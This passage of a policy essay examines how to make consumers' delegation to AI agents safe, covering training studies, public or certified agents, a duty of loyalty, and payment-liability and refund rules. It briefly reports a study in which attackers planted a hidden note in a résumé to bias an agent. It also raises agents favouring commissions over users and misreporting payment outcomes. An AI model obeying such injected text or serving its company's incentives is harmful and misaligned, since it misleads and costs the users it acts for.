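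A reasonable rule for home users would let a company tighten a default on its own but require the user's agreement to loosen one. When asking for agreement, the company should explain what could now go wrong and how much it could cost, for example "Muse will be able to spend up to £400 without asking, and you may not get it back". This still relies on people reading a prompt, but they would see one only once or twice a year, so they would be less likely to approve it out of habit.

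## What can training, public provision and liability rules add?

Companies choose the defaults for people who use agents at home, but schools, governments and courts can also affect how safe delegation is. Short courses have improved how people specify a task, but there is little evidence that they help people catch an agent's mistakes. Guaranteeing people a decent agent would help those who can't tell a good one from a bad one. Liability rules could help them too, but much depends on how much effort it takes to get their money back.

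### Training people to specify

*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant trial, which trained people to specify what they want from an AI. Thirty people with little experience of prompting saw how a small game or chatbot behaved, then wrote instructions to reproduce it. Half then practised for 40 minutes with a tutoring program that pointed out missing or incorrect requirements. For example, if someone describing a Tetris game had forgotten the title, the program might ask what was at the top of the board. The other half watched an ordinary video about prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

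On a second test with new tasks, the first group's average score rose from 22% to 41%, while the other group's rose by about one point. Trained participants left out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6), but they got slightly more requirements wrong. They also had examples of the correct result to describe. Someone booking a hotel has to think of refundability without seeing it in an example, which may be harder to teach.

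Weaker participants did not catch up, because starting scores had no clear relationship with gains. If everyone gains 19 points, someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at 30% remain 20 points apart. Both would still write better instructions, which may matter more for safety than the gap between them. The test took place in the same 90-minute session as the training, so it can't show whether the gains lasted.

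Ma and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the training. A popular prompt-rewriting tool improved people's instructions but did not close the gap between the two groups. A newer model followed the stated requirements more closely, but people still needed to state them.

Training can also lead more people to use AI without making them much better at it. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on identifying legal issues. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41% and raised scores by 0.27 grade points, about a third of a letter grade. Most of the benefit seemed to come from more students using the model, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

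More use helped in that exam, but more use of agents could bring harm as well as benefit. A course that persuades nervous beginners to delegate more, without improving how they check the results, would expose them to more accidents. If evaluators measured only adoption, they would judge the course a success.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school pupils using a language model on science problems. It reports that pupils who attended were less likely to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than those who did not. They also scored modestly better on the task, but both groups' scores were low, and the study does not claim lasting effects. A larger Swiss trial, *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), randomly assigns whole schools and will track students' applications for apprenticeships, but it runs until the end of 2028.

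### Training people to catch mistakes

Even long training does not reliably protect people from a convincing error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

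Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored an average of 14 percentage points lower across all six cases, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points across those three. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors used them.

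The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the damage from the errors. But the participants knew medicine and had studied the weaknesses of language models, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an afternoon course will turn novices into reliable checkers.

The closest thing to training people to supervise agents is an experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated workplace, 303 people completed realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé could bias the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts were sometimes more vulnerable than others because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

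After experiencing the attacks, more than 90% of those who recognised the risks said they would be more cautious in future, but Li and colleagues did not test whether these people caught a later attack. The experiment with planted coding defects provides better evidence that practice with feedback helps, because participants improved after receiving feedback. However, it had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating similar tasks.

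A specific warning can work better than general education. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a language model set up to change their political views. Some received a brief warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI in general.

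An agent could give an equally specific warning, for example that a booking may have gone through even if the agent reports a failed payment. But people in the persuasion study only had to resist an argument, while a traveller would have to check their card statement. Warnings can also backfire. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, apparently because the warnings made the agent seem transparent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy.

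AI literacy scores are a poor substitute for testing what people do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the role of a language model rated their own AI literacy about 7% higher than a comparison group did, but rated themselves no better at recognising persuasion by AI. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees improved on quizzes about the course but not significantly on a general test of AI literacy. Neither trial taught people to supervise or check an agent and then tested whether they caught its mistakes on a new task.

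Training also has to reach the people who need it. The US Department of Labor issued guidance in August 2025 encouraging the use of federal workforce funds for AI skills. Du and Turner Lee (2025) report in *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion* that the Trump administration had withdrawn $2.75 billion intended for internet access, basic digital skills and technical support a few months earlier, and that a third of Americans lack foundational technology skills. A course in delegating to agents would be of little use to someone who struggles to open a bank statement online.

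### A guaranteed agent

A government could instead guarantee everyone an agent that needs less skill to use safely. Sharp and colleagues discuss this as "universal basic agency". They use the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that people need whatever they want to do with their lives. They argue that if an agent is a primary good, justice requires that everyone can use one of sufficient quality, though some people may have better agents or more of them.

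Project Deal suggested that users are bad at judging an agent's quality, which is a reason to guarantee a minimum. Certification could make choosing an agent safer. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certifying agents that can prove they have a user's permission, stop when the user withdraws it, keep records that others can audit, and limit the data they collect. Under this proposal, websites could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse uncertified ones.

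Zhang and Xu designed their scheme mainly to settle disputes over access between platforms and agents. In their economic model, it reduced the losses from giving either side full control, but they chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from real disputes. To protect less skilled users, a certificate would also have to cover how agents handle vague instructions and whether they report their failures. An agent tested only on clear requests could be certified even if it works well for experts and badly for everyone else. Certification also costs money, which favours large companies, and a certificate could be out of date after the next model update.

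A publicly funded agent could do things that companies have little reason to do. Sharp and colleagues suggest that it could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them, since this kind of paperwork burdens people with low incomes most. The case for a public agent becomes stronger if governments redesign their services around agents, because people without one would then find those services harder to use.

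Cost is one objection. At a hypothetical price of $5 a month, an agent for each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $16 billion a year, more than five times the total funding withdrawn from digital inclusion. Limiting the offer to people with low incomes would be cheaper, but proving that they qualify would require the sort of paperwork the agent is supposed to help them with.

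A government that buys AI agents from a single company may find it hard to switch. Sharp and colleagues warn that such lock-in could weaken competition and increase inequality, and note that governments have a mixed record of running digital services. One provider would hold all of people's instructions, permissions and past bookings, and the least skilled would probably find it hardest to move them.

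State control worries me less in hotel bookings than in disputes with the state itself.

A public agent that can read someone's email and bank records is a tempting source of information for officials. An agent paid for by a benefits office may also not argue hard for a user who wants to appeal against that office. An independent operator that is legally barred from sharing users' data would reduce both risks but not remove them.

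Subsidising private agents would preserve more choice than providing a public one and make it easier to switch. But people would still have to choose well, so a subsidy would protect less skilled users better if it covered only certified agents. Public and private agents also both need access to shops and websites. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. They report that a standard emerging from US litigation between Amazon and Perplexity would require the platform's permission as well as the user's. Under that standard, shops could block even an excellent public agent.

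### A duty to the user

Lawyers and trustees have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of those of the people they serve. A similar duty for companies that supply agents would stop an agent from choosing a worse hotel because it pays a higher commission. Meta plans to charge fees on sales through Muse, which makes such a conflict of interest a realistic concern. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* notes that research by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator, explores whether agents might put commercial incentives first.

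The duty of loyalty would apply however badly the user had written the instructions, but it is harder to enforce. Travellers can't tell when an agent chose a hotel for its commission, so they have no reason to complain, and regulators would have to audit recommendations across many users. Honest mistakes, such as booking the wrong weekend, would require a separate duty to take reasonable care. A company can also be loyal only to interests it knows about. If someone asks for "something cheap", it is debatable whether a refundable room at $20 more serves them better.

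Existing law covers AI agents that businesses use with their customers. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) adds that the CMA can use its new powers to fine businesses for an agent's conduct just as it can for a person's. A hotel is therefore responsible if its agent makes false claims about cancellation. The guidance is about businesses' agents, so it leaves open what happens when a traveller's own agent misreads an accurate policy.

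### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

Refund rights for payments depend heavily on whether the customer authorised them. For the US, Agentic Payment Research's *Regulation and Compliance* cites Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. It broadly defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without the customer's actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. If customers give another person their card or password, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them. This rule suits a relative who borrows a card, but how it applies to software is unsettled.

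In the UK and EU, liability for a payment depends mainly on whether the payer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The rules also require strong customer authentication. According to Freshfields (2026), this generally means two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the payer must know the amount and who will receive it. Someone who lets an agent spend freely within a monthly budget doesn't know either of these in advance.

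Giving an agent a budget without approving specific purchases can weaken a later claim. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month without authorising any particular purchase, and considers it unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised. A lawyer quoted in another of the firm's articles says that one would first have to establish whether the agent exceeded its authority. This is easier for a traveller who wrote "refundable rooms only, $500 at most" than for one who wrote "book me something cheap", who may have no specific limit to cite.

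Applied to the hotel booking, the general rules suggest roughly these answers, though courts have yet to settle how they apply to agents:

| What went wrong | Did the user authorise the payment? | Best chance of a refund |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card without involving the agent | No | The bank |
| The agent exceeded a limit that the user had set | Arguably not | The bank or the agent's company |
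| The agent booked the wrong weekend within its budget | Probably | The hotel's cancellation terms or the agent's company |
| The agent paid a fake hotel within its budget | Probably | A card dispute over a room that doesn't exist |

Requiring users to approve each purchase would create a record of what they agreed to, but that record can be used against them. Someone who clicks "approve" without noticing that a booking has the wrong dates has given the bank evidence of consent. A rule that treats every click as informed consent would leave inattentive users with the losses that the approval prompt was supposed to prevent.

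British regulators spent much of 2026 asking whether these rules need to change. Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026) says that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, committed in March to consider new rules for agent payments. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a Treasury consultation then asked about authentication, consent and liability. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. In the EU, The Fine Print (2026) reports that new legislation will make technical companies liable for losses, up to the value of the payment, if they fail to support strong authentication. The legislation might apply to some companies behind agents, but it would not cover a correctly authenticated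 payment for the wrong room.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agent purchases, and that payment systems are developing competing ways to identify agents and verify what users intended. A record of the user's intention could prove that an agent disobeyed, or that a vague instruction allowed the purchase. Retailers remain uncertain about liability despite these frameworks. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* describes a survey of 100 senior managers at British online retailers, in which 24% said that liability for a disputed £2,000 agent purchase would depend on the details.

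### Refunds that people have to claim

Even a clear right to a refund helps some people more than others. A customer has to notice the loss, know about the right, find out whom to contact, collect evidence and persist after a refusal. A small disadvantage at each of these five steps can become a large one overall. Suppose a skilled user has a 90% chance of managing each step and a less skilled user has a 70% chance. If the steps are independent, the first recovers the money 59% of the time and the second 17%. If people only had to notice the loss and report it, those figures would rise to 81% and 49%. These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no published data on whether less skilled users of agents claim less often.

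Reporting deadlines add to the problem. A US customer who loses a debit card can be liable for up to $50 if they report it within two business days of discovering the loss, but up to $500 if they report it later. Someone who rarely checks their account or doesn't know the rule could therefore pay ten times as much for the same theft.

Britain's scheme for bank-transfer fraud removes some of the steps in getting compensation. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse people up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into sending money, even though the victims authorised the payments. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, but not if the customer's vulnerability made it hard to avoid the scam. Victims don't have to prove that the bank did anything wrong, so people who are good at arguing lose much of their advantage.

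Under the scheme, victims still have to notice the fraud and report it. Banks may also deduct up to £100 from each claim, so someone who loses £90 could get nothing. The scheme doesn't cover card payments or cases where an honest shop sends the wrong shoes. It is less clear whether it would cover a fraud that deceived only the agent, since the scheme is designed for cases where the customer is deceived.

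The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* says that sharing data from the scheme has helped the FCA monitor banks, and that banks have improved their controls and reduced fraud as a result. This is plausible, because a bank that covers fraud losses has a reason to prevent them, but the response does not rule out other causes. Total payouts would not show whether the scheme reaches less skilled people. Finding out would require a survey of victims, including those who never reported their loss.

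Companies that run agents could make some refunds automatic, because they have records of both the request and the purchase. When Muse booked the same hotel stay twice, software could have spotted the duplicate and cancelled it before the reporter noticed. Software would be less reliable at catching a room that met every stated requirement but was not what the user wanted. Companies would also be judging their own mistakes, so they might interpret the records in their own favour. US and UK law already require a bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, and legislators could place a similar burden on the company that holds an agent's records.

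Customers would eventually pay for these refunds through higher prices. In the earlier example of 100 purchases with one £400 mistake, covering every mistake that users missed would cost £3.60 per purchase for the inattentive user and 80p for the attentive one. With equal numbers of each, a flat charge would be £2.20, so attentive users would subsidise inattentive ones. Some people might also check less if they expected a refund. A small charge for each claim would discourage that, but it would be hardest on people with little money and would not make mistakes easier to notice.
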